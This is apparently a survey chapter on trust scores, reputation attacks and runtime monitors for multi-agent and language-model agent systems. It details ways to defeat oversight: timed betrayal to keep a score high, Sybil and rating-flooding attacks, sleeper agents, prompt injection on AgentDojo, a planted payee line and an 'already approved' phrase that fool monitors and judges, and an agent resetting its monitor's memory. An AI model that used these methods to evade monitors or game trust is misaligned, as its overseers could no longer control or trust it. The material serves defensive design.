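Designers used to test reputation systems mostly against agents that cheat at random, but Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, tested them against agents that plan their attacks. They simulated a market with 100 buyers and 750 sellers over 1,000 days. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a planned attack. The table gives the cheating sellers' profits as a percentage of honest sellers' profits when buyers used the Beta score. The first row is for sellers that cheated at random.

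| Strategy | Weakness it exploits | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat at random | None in particular | 62.9% |
| Be honest for 45 days, cheat for 15, then change accounts | Bad reports arrive late | 59.2% |
| Be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones | All sales count equally | 126.2% |
| Cheat continually under new names | Strangers outrank known cheats | 229.0% |
| Offer the same goods through many accounts | Buyers choose arbitrarily among equal scores | 307.3% |

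The score was effective against random cheats, who earned less than honest sellers. It also withstood the attack that relied on late reports, because buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to newcomers. Sellers who used the other three attacks earned more than honest ones. Those with many accounts won sales by crowding out competitors, without having to cheat their customers.

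These results come from one simulation run per system, though Kerr and Cohen report that other runs gave very similar results. The test also favored the reputation systems, because buyers always told one another the truth and nobody tuned the attacks.

### Good conduct followed by betrayal

Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, worked out how often an agent can cheat without its score declining in the long run. Suppose its Beta score is T = g/t, where g is α + v and t is α + β + v + f. After one bad act and θ good ones, the score is (g + θ) / (t + θ + 1). Setting this equal to T gives

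θ = T / (1 − T)

An agent can therefore hold a score of 0.8 forever by following each bad act with four good ones. From 8/10, the bad act takes the score to 8/11, and four good acts bring it to 12/15, which is 0.8 again. Holding 0.9 takes nine good acts for each bad one. The agent does not need to know the observer's settings. The score is accurate in the sense that four in five acts are good, but the agent chooses which act is bad.

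*SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for language-model agents, grants an agent more access once its Beta score exceeds a threshold such as 0.98. By the same formula, 49 good acts would offset each violation. SAFEFLOW therefore also needs its separate rule that bars an agent from any level of access it has mishandled.

Salehi-Abari and White propose a trust update rule under which each betrayal takes more good acts to recover from than the one before. Every bad act permanently reduces the credit for later good acts and increases the penalty for later bad ones. With a starting credit of 0.1, a starting penalty of 0.2 and a growth rate of 0.1, recovery takes 4 good acts after the first betrayal, 8 after the second and 15 after the third. They prove that the number of good acts required keeps rising, so no fixed cycle of cheating works forever. But an honest agent that makes occasional mistakes faces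 the same rising penalties, and the rule doesn't protect against an agent that needs to betray only once.

A trust score can also take time to fall after an agent starts to misbehave. In *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a system that guards a memory shared by several agents, a "sleeper" agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began to insert contradictory information. Its trust score fell from 0.902 to 0.249 over the next 100 operations. The system detected the sleeper, but only from the false entries it had already made.

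An attacker can also take over an agent that has earned its peers' trust through honest behavior. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can exploit its peers' trust to spread malicious instructions until the whole network is compromised.

### Shedding a bad name

A stranger's Beta score of 1/2 is higher than that of any agent with more bad outcomes than good ones. Such an agent can raise its score by registering again under a new name. The obvious defence is to treat newcomers badly, and Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* whether a community can avoid doing so.

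In Friedman and Resnick's model, players meet at random and play a game in which each does better by cheating, although both do better if neither cheats than if both do. Everyone can see the history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free. Cooperation can survive if newcomers accept poor treatment from established players. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with a small rate of mistakes or malice, no other stable arrangement produces substantially more cooperation, so distrust of honest newcomers is unavoidable when names are free.

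Charging an entry fee for a new name allows people to trust newcomers, but it keeps out anyone who expects to gain little from joining. Friedman and Resnick also propose certificates that give each person a single pseudonym for a given community, which the person cannot replace, without revealing who the person is. Everybody then depends on the issuer to give each person only one.

Kerr and Cohen tested a system that limits how far a seller can exploit a good reputation. A seller must set aside trust units in proportion to the value of each sale, and loses them if it cheats. This reduced the profit of sellers that were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones to 35.3% of honest sellers' profit. Sellers that continually re-entered the market under new accounts still made 291.7% of honest sellers' profit, because every new account started with some free units. A fee or a permanent name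 also does not deter a seller that is about to leave the market, because it no longer needs its reputation.

### One attacker under many names

In a Sybil attack, one participant presents many identities at once. This defeats a Byzantine threshold, and it also lets an agent supply its own good reviews. Douceur asked whether the members of an open system could prevent the attack themselves by making each identity prove that it has resources of its own, for example by solving a puzzle that takes a minute of computing. Each version of the idea has a limit:

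- An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present ρ identities.
- If a verifier tests identities one after another, the attacker can reuse the same computer and present any number of them.
- If a verifier accepts anyone whom q accepted identities vouch for, q attackers can vouch for any number of invented participants.
- If honest verifiers don't coordinate the times of their tests, even an attacker with minimal resources can obtain about c/q identities, where c is the number of honest participants.

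If each identity needs ten vouchers, an attacker could exploit a lack of coordination among 1,000 honest participants to obtain 100 identities. Douceur concludes that a large system needs a central authority to ensure that each participant has only one identity. *The Sybil Attack* also points out that some systems depend on such an authority without acknowledging it. One storage network named its machines by their internet addresses, so it relied on the organisation that allocates them. A privacy feature that let machines change address would have removed this protection.

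Many later papers accepted this conclusion or left the problem open. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers and found that about half either recommended certification or described the problem without solving it. *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, by Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru, explains that a central authority must be correct and always available, and that the whole system may fail if the authority does. A designer who adds one to make trust measurements reliable must therefore assume that the authority itself can be trusted.

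### False and collusive ratings

Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had built up good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious and the sale fell through, but the reputation system had not flagged it.

One defence is to give less weight to ratings from people with poor reputations. Colluders can get around this by first raising one another's reputations, and the discounting can also suppress true warnings. Kerr and Cohen compared the Beta system, in which buyers believed every report, with the similar TRAVOS system, in which buyers discounted reports from unproven sources. Sellers that were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones earned 126.2% of honest sellers' profit under Beta and 225.1% under TRAVOS. Every report in the simulation was true, so discounting could only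 do harm there, but it would help more in a market with many liars.

A system can also accept only praise, which prevents anyone from damaging a rival's reputation with false complaints. But, as Hoffman and colleagues note, honest participants then have no way to report an agent that falsely promotes itself.

### Reputation in an open registry of agents

These attacks now have a large real target. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on public blockchains, which are shared ledgers that no single party controls. It launched in January 2026, with one registry for agents' identities and another for ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined its first months on three blockchains, Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base. By 13 May, ERC-8004 had about 173,000 registered agents and 155,000 ratings.

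Anyone except an agent's owner or authorised operator can rate it, without showing that they have ever dealt with it. An owner can get around the ban on rating its own agent by opening a new account. The registry offers a plain average of the ratings and accepts enormous positive and negative values. To move an average of n ratings from m to any target τ, an attacker submits a single rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

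The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. The median cost of submitting a rating ranged from $0.0027 on Base to $0.055 on Ethereum. Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would not help much, because the median agent would need only one extra perfect rating to average 90.

Xiong and colleagues traced the source of the first money each reviewer's account received. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probable fake identities because those reviewers shared an original funder. A shared funder doesn't prove common control, but the largest groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels. On Base, removing the flagged reviewers' ratings left 86.8% of rated agents with no ratings. The study did not establish whether anyone lost money as a result.

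The standard's designers warn about fake identities in their specification, and they expect other services to filter the ratings rather than treat the raw average as reliable. But Xiong and colleagues found that the system the designers envisage for judging reviewers does not yet exist. They recommend several changes that depend on one another. A median resists a single extreme rating, but an attacker who can supply half of the ratings still controls it, so the registry must also limit each funder's influence. The registry could require proof of payment with each rating, but an attacker could obtain that proof by paying itself.

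*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses self-payment by looking at where the money comes from. It uses 157 days of payments between agents, 66 million transactions worth $6.1 million, and rates each provider by the payment paths that connect it to providers a buyer already trusts. One version measures the maximum flow along these paths, which is limited by their narrowest point. Payments among fake accounts, however many, don't widen the accounts' connection to the honest part of the network.

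In simulated attacks on the ratings seen by 813 buyers, manipulation cost the equivalent of 20% of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under the usual method, which recommends whatever similar buyers chose. The absolute cost of an attack may still be small, because the average transaction was worth only about nine cents. Even an honest new provider would also find it hard to earn a good rating if it had few connections.

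Rankings based on use rather than payment have the same weakness. *Internet 3.0* (2025) simulated groups of five to ten agents that inflated their rank by calling one another. Giving more weight to calls that produced good work reduced the effect substantially, provided the system could measure quality.

### Identity and attestation

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to an accountable person or organisation. A proof-of-personhood scheme would issue at most one root credential to each person, and other agents could see which identities belonged to the same owner. A reputation service could then disregard a hundred endorsements that all came from one owner. The scheme needs the kind of authority that Douceur described, gives up some of the privacy that pseudonyms provide, and doesn't stop real people from colluding. *Distributed General-Purpose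 Agent Networks* (2026) notes that existing work has not fully solved the problem of verifiably linking an agent's user, its code and the party responsible for it.

Attestation is signed evidence about what an agent runs or has done, from a source other than the agent. ERC-8004 specifies a third registry for this evidence. Validators could repeat an agent's work, backed by a deposit they would lose for reporting falsely. They could also supply a cryptographic proof that a model produced a given output, or rely on a report from secure hardware. Xiong and colleagues found no working deployment of this registry on the three blockchains.

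A sound hardware attestation can establish that the Reader runs a particular language model, assuming the hardware and its maker are reliable. Even so, the model could still follow instructions hidden in a web page.

Signed evidence about conduct has a similar limit, because a company can sign a false measurement. *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) designs a way for companies to exchange trust scores for their agents' tools, but leaves deliberately inflated scores to future work. It suggests attaching signed measurements and logs to every change in a score. A signature would show which company supplied a measurement, and auditors could then look for inconsistencies.

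### Proving statements about trust

Some researchers have tried to verify trust itself instead of estimating it. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023), in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*, use trust in the sense of a judgement about one task. In their example, a delivery vehicle has an excellent record but a low battery, so a customer shouldn't rely on it today. Event-B is a formal method in which a designer builds a model in stages and software checks that every step preserves certain conditions, called invariants. The conditions for recording that agent i trusts a group j with task t become stricter at each stage:

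1. The group j must be able to do t.
2. Agent i must also know j's abilities.
3. The group j must also have committed itself to doing t for i.

The software automatically proved that recording a new trust relationship preserves two invariants: no agent trusts itself with a task, and every agent has an agent it can trust with each task.

These proofs show that the program applies its definition of trust consistently, but not that any agent deserves trust, because the abilities, knowledge and commitments are all inputs. Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah explicitly assume a cooperative setting in which agents share information and know one another's abilities perfectly. They use public commitments as a stand-in for private intentions and represent each commitment as true or false. A malicious Mailer could publicly commit to stop sending without meaning it. The model would record the Mailer as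 trusted, and both proofs would remain valid.

*Runtime Verification of Deontic and Trust Models in Multiagent Interactions* (Osman, 2008) describes how an agent can use a model checker to decide whether to join a particular interaction with particular partners. Just before it would join, the agent gives the model checker a public model of the interaction, such as the steps of an auction, and a set of rules about what the participants may, must or can do and whom they trust with what. A buyer might declare that it can't pay by credit card. The model checker then looks for a way the interaction could violate one of the agent's own constraints.

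The method needs no access to the agents' internal programs, which their owners may want to keep private. It can find a bad match that checking the auction alone would miss, such as a seller that accepts only credit cards. But the result holds only when the participants follow the public model and their declarations are true. If the Mailer declares that it never sends after replying to a notice, the Filer's check will succeed whether or not this is true.

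### Whether trust fills the gap left by verification

A proof's guarantee depends on somebody complying, and a record of past conduct is often the best available evidence about who will. This is a good argument for trust modelling when conduct is stable. An owner choosing among ten mail services should prefer one with a long, clean record. In Kerr and Cohen's market, sellers who cheated at random earned less than honest sellers because buyers preferred sellers with such records.

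A high score can't replace the compliance assumption in a proof against malicious agents. Suppose the Mailer has 98 good outcomes and no bad ones, so its Beta score is 99/100. An honest Mailer could have this record, but so could one that behaves well exactly 98 times and then leaks the salaries. Any score based only on the record is the same for both. The Mailer must be merely unreliable, not malicious, for 0.99 to be a sensible estimate of the chance that its next message will be fine.

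Scores also help an owner decide what to check, since nobody can check everything. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) measures trust as the drop in the number of checks an agent makes on a partner once it can remember the partner's record. Using scores this way saves effort when the risk is ordinary mistakes, but a patient attacker can earn a high score before it acts. If the owner inspects every message from a new agent but only one in ten from an agent with a score above 0.98, a message in which a high-scoring attacker leaks data has a 90% chance of escaping inspection. It is therefore safer to use scores to decide how closely to check routine work, and to keep checking every action whose failure the owner could not accept.

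Xiong and colleagues write that relying on a score makes sense only if manipulating it costs more than the manipulator can gain. An owner can move towards this by limiting what even a highly rated agent may do, so that a single betrayal gains less than the agent's reputation cost to build. Like other penalties, this deters only those who want to stay in business.

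## What a runtime monitor can and cannot enforce

Even with a good trust score, the owner can't be sure what the Mailer will send next. A gate between the Mailer and the network makes this prediction unnecessary, because it can refuse a message regardless of the Mailer's record or motives. But the gate can base its decision only on what has happened so far in the current run, which limits the policies it can enforce.

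### Why a halting monitor enforces only safety properties

Schneider studied monitors that follow a program, called the target, step by step and halt it just before a step that would break the policy. Firewalls and many operating-system checks work this way. Such a monitor has no information about the target's future steps or what it would have done in other circumstances. Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet before such a monitor can enforce it. Let P be the policy, Π the set of runs the target can produce, and P̂ a test that a single run passes or fails.

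1. The policy judges each run separately: P(Π) means ∀σ ∈ Π: P̂(σ). The monitor has only the current run to test.
2. Nothing that happens later can repair a bad run: for every finite run τ, ¬P̂(τ) ⇒ ∀σ: ¬P̂(τσ). The target might stop immediately after τ, so the monitor can't wait to see whether a later step puts things right.
3. Every bad run is already bad after finitely many steps: ¬P̂(σ) ⇒ ∃i: ¬P̂(σ[..i]), where σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ. The monitor has to halt the target at some particular step.

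Together, these conditions mean that every unacceptable run has a finite prefix that no continuation can make acceptable. That is the definition of a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties.

The converse is false. The thirty-second deadline for fetching a page is a safety property, but no monitor of this kind can enforce it. A monitor can halt the Reader after twenty-nine seconds, but it can't halt the clock, so the page is late anyway. Schneider points out that a similar limit counted in execution steps would be enforceable, since halting the target also stops the count. (The user would still not get the page.)

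### The two-state monitor at work

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata, which consist of states and rules for moving between them as events arrive. His automaton for "No Send after FileRead" has two states, and the version for the owner's rule differs only in that it reacts to confidential files alone:

- In the state "unread", every event is allowed. A confidential read moves the automaton to "read", and any other event leaves it where it is.
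- In the state "read", every event except a send is allowed and leaves the automaton where it is. There is no transition for a send, so the monitor stops it.

Here is the automaton on the two traces that introduced the rule:

| Trace | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Reader fetches a page: allowed, stays in "unread" | Mailer sends a summary: allowed, stays in "unread" | Filer opens the salary file: allowed, moves to "read" |
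| Unacceptable | Reader fetches a page: allowed, stays in "unread" | Filer opens the salary file: allowed, moves to "read" | Mailer tries to send a summary: refused |

The monitor stores a single fact, whether anyone has opened a confidential file. The earlier proof of the same rule assumed that the Filer gives notice and that the Mailer stops sending before it replies. The monitor needs neither assumption. If a malicious Mailer replies to the notice and then tries to send a message, the automaton is already in the "read" state, so the monitor blocks the message.

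A monitor can halt the whole assistant over one message, or it can notify the assistant and let it try a different step. Schneider shows that the second option does not let a monitor enforce any additional policies, so the choice between them is a practical one. Several monitors running together enforce all of their policies, so the owner can add rules one at a time.

### Availability, secrecy and stricter substitutes

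A runtime monitor can enforce access control, because each violation is a particular forbidden operation. It cannot enforce availability, in the sense that nobody is forever denied a resource, because availability is a liveness property. No finite run definitely violates it, so the third condition fails.

Information flow fails the first condition. Suppose the Mailer sends a newsletter at nine o'clock if the average salary is above a certain figure and at ten if it is below. Each run contains one harmless message. The leak appears only when someone compares runs with different salaries, and the monitor observes only one run.

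A monitor can still protect a secret by enforcing a stricter policy. If P′ implies P, a monitor that enforces P′ also enforces P. For example, "no send after a confidential read" stops the newsletter at either time once the file is open. However, P′ also forbids some runs that satisfy P. At the extreme, a policy that allows no runs implies every safety property.

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a language-model agent does banking, travel and office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the data it reads. The agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks without a monitor, 33.2% under an information-flow policy, and 62.5% under a provenance policy, which considers what each action depended on. The two policies were about equally secure, and the provenance policy cut successful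 attacks from 14.1% to 0.9%. The less restrictive provenance policy was therefore clearly better here, though the agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did without a monitor.

### Monitors that can edit a run

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, gave the monitor more options by modeling it as an edit automaton, which can suppress actions the target attempts and insert actions of its own. They require it to be sound, meaning that its output always satisfies the policy, and transparent, meaning that it leaves any run that already satisfies the policy essentially unchanged.

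Take the policy that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. The run "pay" is unacceptable but "pay, confirm" is fine, so Schneider's second condition fails and no halting monitor will do. An edit automaton can manage it:

1. When the agent attempts a payment, the monitor withholds it and lets the agent continue as though the payment had gone through.
2. If the agent then confirms, the monitor releases the payment and the confirmation in order.
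3. If the agent never confirms, the payment never takes effect.

The monitor can't make a malicious agent confirm anything. It achieves the policy by ensuring that an unconfirmed payment doesn't happen.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that this method works for infinite renewal properties, provided that the empty run is acceptable and a program can test whether any finite run is. Under a renewal property, an infinite run is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are. During an acceptable run, the monitor therefore keeps reaching points where it can safely release what it has withheld. These properties include every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "any run that does something eventually performs an audit".

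An edit automaton cannot enforce general availability, the requirement that every resource an agent opens is eventually closed. Consider a run that opens 1, opens 2, closes 1, opens 3, closes 2, opens 4, and so on. Every resource is eventually closed, but at least one is always open, so the monitor can never release anything. An edit automaton cannot enforce secrecy either, because it also observes only one run.

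The method also works only for actions that can be delayed. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor can't pretend to send an email if the agent needs the recipient's reply before it continues, and it can't take back an email it has already sent. It may also be unable to insert an action that requires a secret key it doesn't hold.

These limits matter for language-model agents, whose tool calls often have immediate effects on the outside world. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) analyses a gate that must allow, block or replace each call before it takes effect. Even if the gate always receives correct answers to the questions its policy depends on, it can enforce only safety properties. For example, it can't enforce a rule that every payment must eventually be confirmed, because it can't retract a payment that has gone out, and blocking the payment would interfere with an agent that was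 about to confirm it. Being able to replace calls doesn't let the gate enforce any more properties. An owner who wants the extra power of edit automata therefore has to make it possible to delay actions, for instance by holding outgoing mail in a queue.

### Actions that the monitor can observe but not prevent

The monitor couldn't enforce the thirty-second deadline because it could observe time passing but not prevent it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) turned this into a general theory by dividing actions into controllable ones, which the monitor can stop, and only-observable ones, which it can't.

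A monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. It can't prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can refuse logins. It can't enforce a rule that requires a delivery within three time units of each request, because the rule is broken when the deadline passes without a delivery, and no monitor can stop the clock.

Unlike Schneider's, their conditions are sufficient as well as necessary. A policy is enforceable exactly when:

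- every violating trace has a prefix that ends in a controllable action and that no continuation can make acceptable;
- a program can decide whether a given finite trace is the beginning of some acceptable trace;
- the empty trace is acceptable.

For a policy written as a finite-state machine, a program can check these conditions before deployment and construct the monitor, although the check can be slow for large policies. For some richer policy languages, no program can check the conditions for every policy.

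The distinction between the two kinds of action is especially useful when an agent belongs to someone else. Suppose another company runs the Mailer, and the owner only receives a copy of each message after it has gone out. A send is then observable but not controllable. The trace "confidential read, send" breaks the owner's rule at the send, when the owner can no longer prevent it. The owner does control the read, but the read alone doesn't break the rule because the Mailer might not send anything afterwards. The rule is therefore unenforceable as it stands.

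The owner could make sends controllable by routing the Mailer's traffic through a gateway that the owner runs. If the company refuses, the owner can adopt a stricter rule that nobody may open a confidential file until the Mailer's connection has closed for good. Only a read can violate this rule, so the monitor can enforce it. If no message can leave after the closure, the stricter rule implies the original. Waiting for the closure was also the Filer's safe strategy in the earlier game, but here the owner's monitor makes the Filer wait. The owner must be able to observe the closure directly, because a malicious company could falsely report one.

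Now suppose that the other company runs the Filer and the owner keeps the Mailer. The owner can't prevent a confidential read but can refuse every send after it. The original rule is enforceable because each violation ends in a send, which the owner controls. The rule can still be broken if the company conceals the read, because the monitor will stay in "unread".

### What binds a malicious agent

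The theorems about what a monitor can do assume that every relevant event reaches it and that nobody interferes with it. A malicious agent will attack those assumptions, so the owner has to secure three things.

The first is complete mediation. Schneider warns that a target may have many ways to send a message, some buried deep within it, and that the definition of "Send" has to cover them all. The office assistant's rule did not cover a web request whose address contains the salaries. It is safer to put the monitor where all traffic must pass, such as the only network connection, than to rely on a list of tools that can send.

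The monitor also needs integrity. An agent that can write to the automaton's memory can reset it from "read" to "unread", so Schneider requires that memory to be isolated from the agent. Some systems save time by inserting the checks into the target's own code, but the owner then depends on the tool that inserts them. For a language-model agent, integrity also means that no permitted action may change the policy or the monitor's program. Palumbo and colleagues' guarantee does not cover policies that would allow such a change.

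Finally, the records that reach the monitor must be true, a requirement Palumbo and colleagues call faithful observation. Their monitor, FORGE, keeps a graph that shows which earlier events may have influenced each later one. One of its rules blocks an external message that depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. An unnecessary link in the graph may make the monitor block something harmless, but a missing link can let a leak through. The designers therefore prefer too many links, and count a model's output as dependent on every message in the history it received.

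When these conditions hold, enforcement does not depend on the agent's judgement. In one test of FORGE, a document contained an instruction to send top-secret files to an outside address. An agent protected only by an instruction not to leak sent the files in all five trials. With FORGE, no files left in any trial, and the agent still completed the harmless task each time. Five trials are too few to estimate rates reliably, but the guarantee comes from the monitor's position between the agent and its tools.

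### Rules that need a judgement

A monitor can count payments or compare addresses exactly, but deciding whether a message contains personal data requires interpretation, and today's systems often leave that decision to another language model. Ray shows that such a judge faces an unavoidable trade-off between false alarms and missed violations. For a given amount of information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false alarms, however the judge combines that information.

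Misses accumulate when an attacker can try repeatedly. If a judge misses each violation with probability β, independently of the others, at least one of H attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − β)^H

With a miss rate of β = 0.05 and 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%. An attacker can also raise β. When Ray added a short phrase to the judges' input saying that an administrator had already approved the request, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the eleven judges tested.

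In live runs on AgentDojo, Ray used one small language model to gate another's tool calls. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but the gate blocked 78% of tool calls and the agent's task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A second, more lenient gate blocked 12% of calls and made no clear difference to security. Stronger gate models should improve both security and task success.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next, so recordings of unmonitored agents can't show exactly how well a monitor would work. After a refusal, an agent may try something else, which can turn out worse. Ray repeated 389 attacked tasks with and without the stricter gate. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 34 of them and only with it in 5.

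### Spreading a monitor over several agents

A single monitor for a large system is a bottleneck, and the whole system depends on it. Schneider suggests giving each machine its own automaton, which works well if all the events a rule concerns occur on one machine. The owner's rule is harder to divide because the Filer reads and the Mailer sends.

Suppose one monitor guards the Filer and another guards the Mailer. If the Filer's monitor reports a read only after it happens, the Mailer can send a message before its own monitor receives the report. The monitors must therefore follow the notice-and-reply protocol that the original design prescribed for the Filer and the Mailer. The owner then has to assume that the monitors, rather than the agents, comply with it.

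Research on decentralised monitoring often states openly that it assumes honest monitors. *Decentralized LTL Enforcement* (Gallay and Falcone, 2021) attaches an enforcer to each component. When the system is about to violate a temporal-logic formula, the enforcers pass partial evaluations to one another and correct the event. One algorithm explores every possible correction and picks the one that changes least, but the computation required can grow exponentially. The other lets each enforcer choose locally, which takes less computation but may change more than necessary. Both require that messages arrive reliably and unaltered and that no enforcer is malicious. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (2018) likewise assumes honest monitors and no lost messages. These methods are useful when the components misbehave, but their guarantees do not cover an attacker who captures even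 one monitor.

Testerink, Bulling and Dastani, in *Security and Robustness Issues in Collaborative Runtime Verification*, analyse what happens when attackers disable or query some of the monitors. A network is k-robust if it can still check its required properties after any k of the supporting monitors fail. In their example, four monitors work out whether a car passed a traffic notice board and still ended up in a jam. Each observes or relays something essential, so the network cannot make this check if it loses any one of them. Redundant monitors would fix this, but they can also give an attacker more sources of sensitive information, such as where the car went. An attacker who poses as a member of the network can combine several individually harmless answers to infer something sensitive. Testerink and colleagues assume that the data are correct, so their measure of robustness does not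 cover monitors that report false data.

For lying monitors, Rodríguez, Bonakdarpour and colleagues (2026), in *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults*, prove exact thresholds. Several monitors each hold part of the record of a run, up to t of them are malicious, and the honest ones must reconstruct the whole record. This is possible if and only if at least 2t + 1 monitors witnessed each part:

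1. The t malicious monitors could all report an event that never happened, so an honest monitor can't believe a report until t + 1 monitors have made it.
2. The t malicious monitors could also keep quiet about an event that did happen.
3. A real event therefore needs t witnesses who may stay silent and t + 1 more who will report it, which makes 2t + 1.

If up to t monitors can fail, but only by crashing, t + 1 witnesses are enough because none of them reports events that didn't happen. If up to t monitors can be malicious, a person who consults them from outside needs t + 1 matching verdicts, so that at least one comes from an honest monitor. To guard against one malicious monitor, the owner would therefore need three monitors that all observe every confidential read and every send, and would act only on a verdict that two of them share.

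The result covers properties that nobody can judge from a partial record, such as whether a group of machines agreed. It assumes that malicious monitors can't tamper with the monitored system or forge its underlying records. It also concerns checking a run after it has taken place, so the owner would learn reliably that the Mailer had leaked the salaries, but preventing the leak would still require a gate that the Mailer can't pass.

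### Replaying recorded attacks

A runtime monitor can enforce a rule about past events only if those events were recorded. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis et al., 2026) tests how far current attack benchmarks meet this condition. It replays the benchmarks' recorded tool calls through MonPoly and does not run any agents. MonPoly is an existing monitor for a temporal logic that can refer to particular people, objects and times.

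They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an approval before a risky type of action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting. The rule for deletions and other destructive actions is

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ⧫ approved(a))

where ⧫ means "at some earlier point". A program sorted the tools into types by looking for words such as "delete" or "transfer" in their names.

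The main test used AgentDojo runs by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A second test used STAC, a collection of 483 attacks in which a series of individually harmless calls leads to a harmful one.

| Recorded runs | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 | 70.1% |
| AgentDojo, runs without an attack | 36 of 123 | 29.3% |
| STAC, harmful final step | 347 of 483 | 71.8% |

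With so few harmless runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 38%. Even 22% is too high for a gate that blocks actions automatically, and Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for selecting runs for human review. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call, the last point at which a gate could have blocked the attack.

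The logic contributed little to these figures. An AgentDojo run contains only one user message, at the start, so the user never gets a chance to approve an action. The condition "no earlier approval" is therefore always true, and the rules flag every risky type of action, as a keyword list would. In the banking tasks, where honest agents also move money, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Not all recordings of agents have this problem. In 52.5% of runs in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark without attacks, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

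A more specific rule did better where the recordings contained enough detail. It allows a transfer only to a payee who appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. In the banking tasks, it had a false alarm rate of 24.0%, compared with 44.0% for the general rule on money, but it detected 70.0% of attacks rather than 79.2%. The false alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 harmless banking runs by many models, the specific rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

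This improvement depended on text that an attacker can write, so an attacker could get past the monitor without deceiving the language model. Kekatos and colleagues inserted a single line into each flagged run, formatted like an entry in the account data and naming the attacker as a payee. The monitor accepted the attacker as known in 94.0% of the 403 flagged banking runs. In the office tasks, where a similar rule checks email recipients against known contacts, the same insertion worked in 99.0% of 203 flagged runs.

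Their repaired rule accepts a name only if it comes in the answer to a lookup that the agent actually made. With this rule, the planted lines never succeeded, and detection and false alarms did not change. The weak and repaired rules give identical results on recordings without planted lines, so only a test with an attacker can distinguish them.

The study replayed old runs, so it measured how often rules fire, not how many attacks a live gate would stop. The repair also doesn't cover an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup, which matters in a multi-agent system. If the Mailer asks a malicious Filer for the list of approved recipients, the Filer can add the attacker's address, and the monitor will accept it because it came in reply to a real request.

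## Norms, penalties and evidence when agents can break rules

If another company runs the Mailer and refuses to use the owner's gateway, the owner can't block a forbidden message. The owner can still write the rule into a contract, read copies of the messages afterwards and charge the company for each violation. The rule is then a norm, and the owner tries to ensure that the company would lose more than it gains by breaking it.

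### Why open systems rely on penalties

Researchers who study normative systems, which are multi-agent systems governed by norms, distinguish regimentation, which makes violations impossible, from sanctions, which penalise them. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) formalises this distinction. Let Viol(M, n) be the set of traces of a model M that violate the norm n. Regimentation removes the traces in Viol(M, n) from the system, while sanctions leave them in and attach a fact to each, such as "the Mailer owes $500".

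With regimentation, a designer can hope to prove that the norm itself holds, for example that no send follows a confidential read, but with sanctions only that every violation leads to a penalty. Even this weaker guarantee requires someone to detect each violation, and *Reasoning about Norms Revision* assumes a perfect monitor for every norm.

Much of this research concerns electronic institutions, which are software environments that set norms for their participants, check for violations and impose sanctions. An online auction house, for example, can regiment its closing time by refusing late bids, but if buyers pay by bank transfer, it can't force the winner to pay. Fornara and Colombetti, in *Specifying and Enforcing Norms in Artificial Institutions*, argue that open systems need sanctions because autonomous agents can't be relied on to comply.

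Sometimes an agent also ought to break a rule. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a robot guide dog whose owner tells it to cross on a green light while a car is running the red light. They argue that designers can list every desirable and undesirable situation in advance only in small, controlled environments. In their scheme, an institution waives the sanction if the agent can justify breaking the rule. A malicious agent can break a rule and invent an emergency afterwards, so this approach suits rules whose violation can be tolerated.

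### Norms that survive some violations

In *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2009) point out that norm violations may be hard to detect and penalties hard to impose, for instance across national borders. They therefore ask how many agents can ignore a norm before it stops achieving its purpose.

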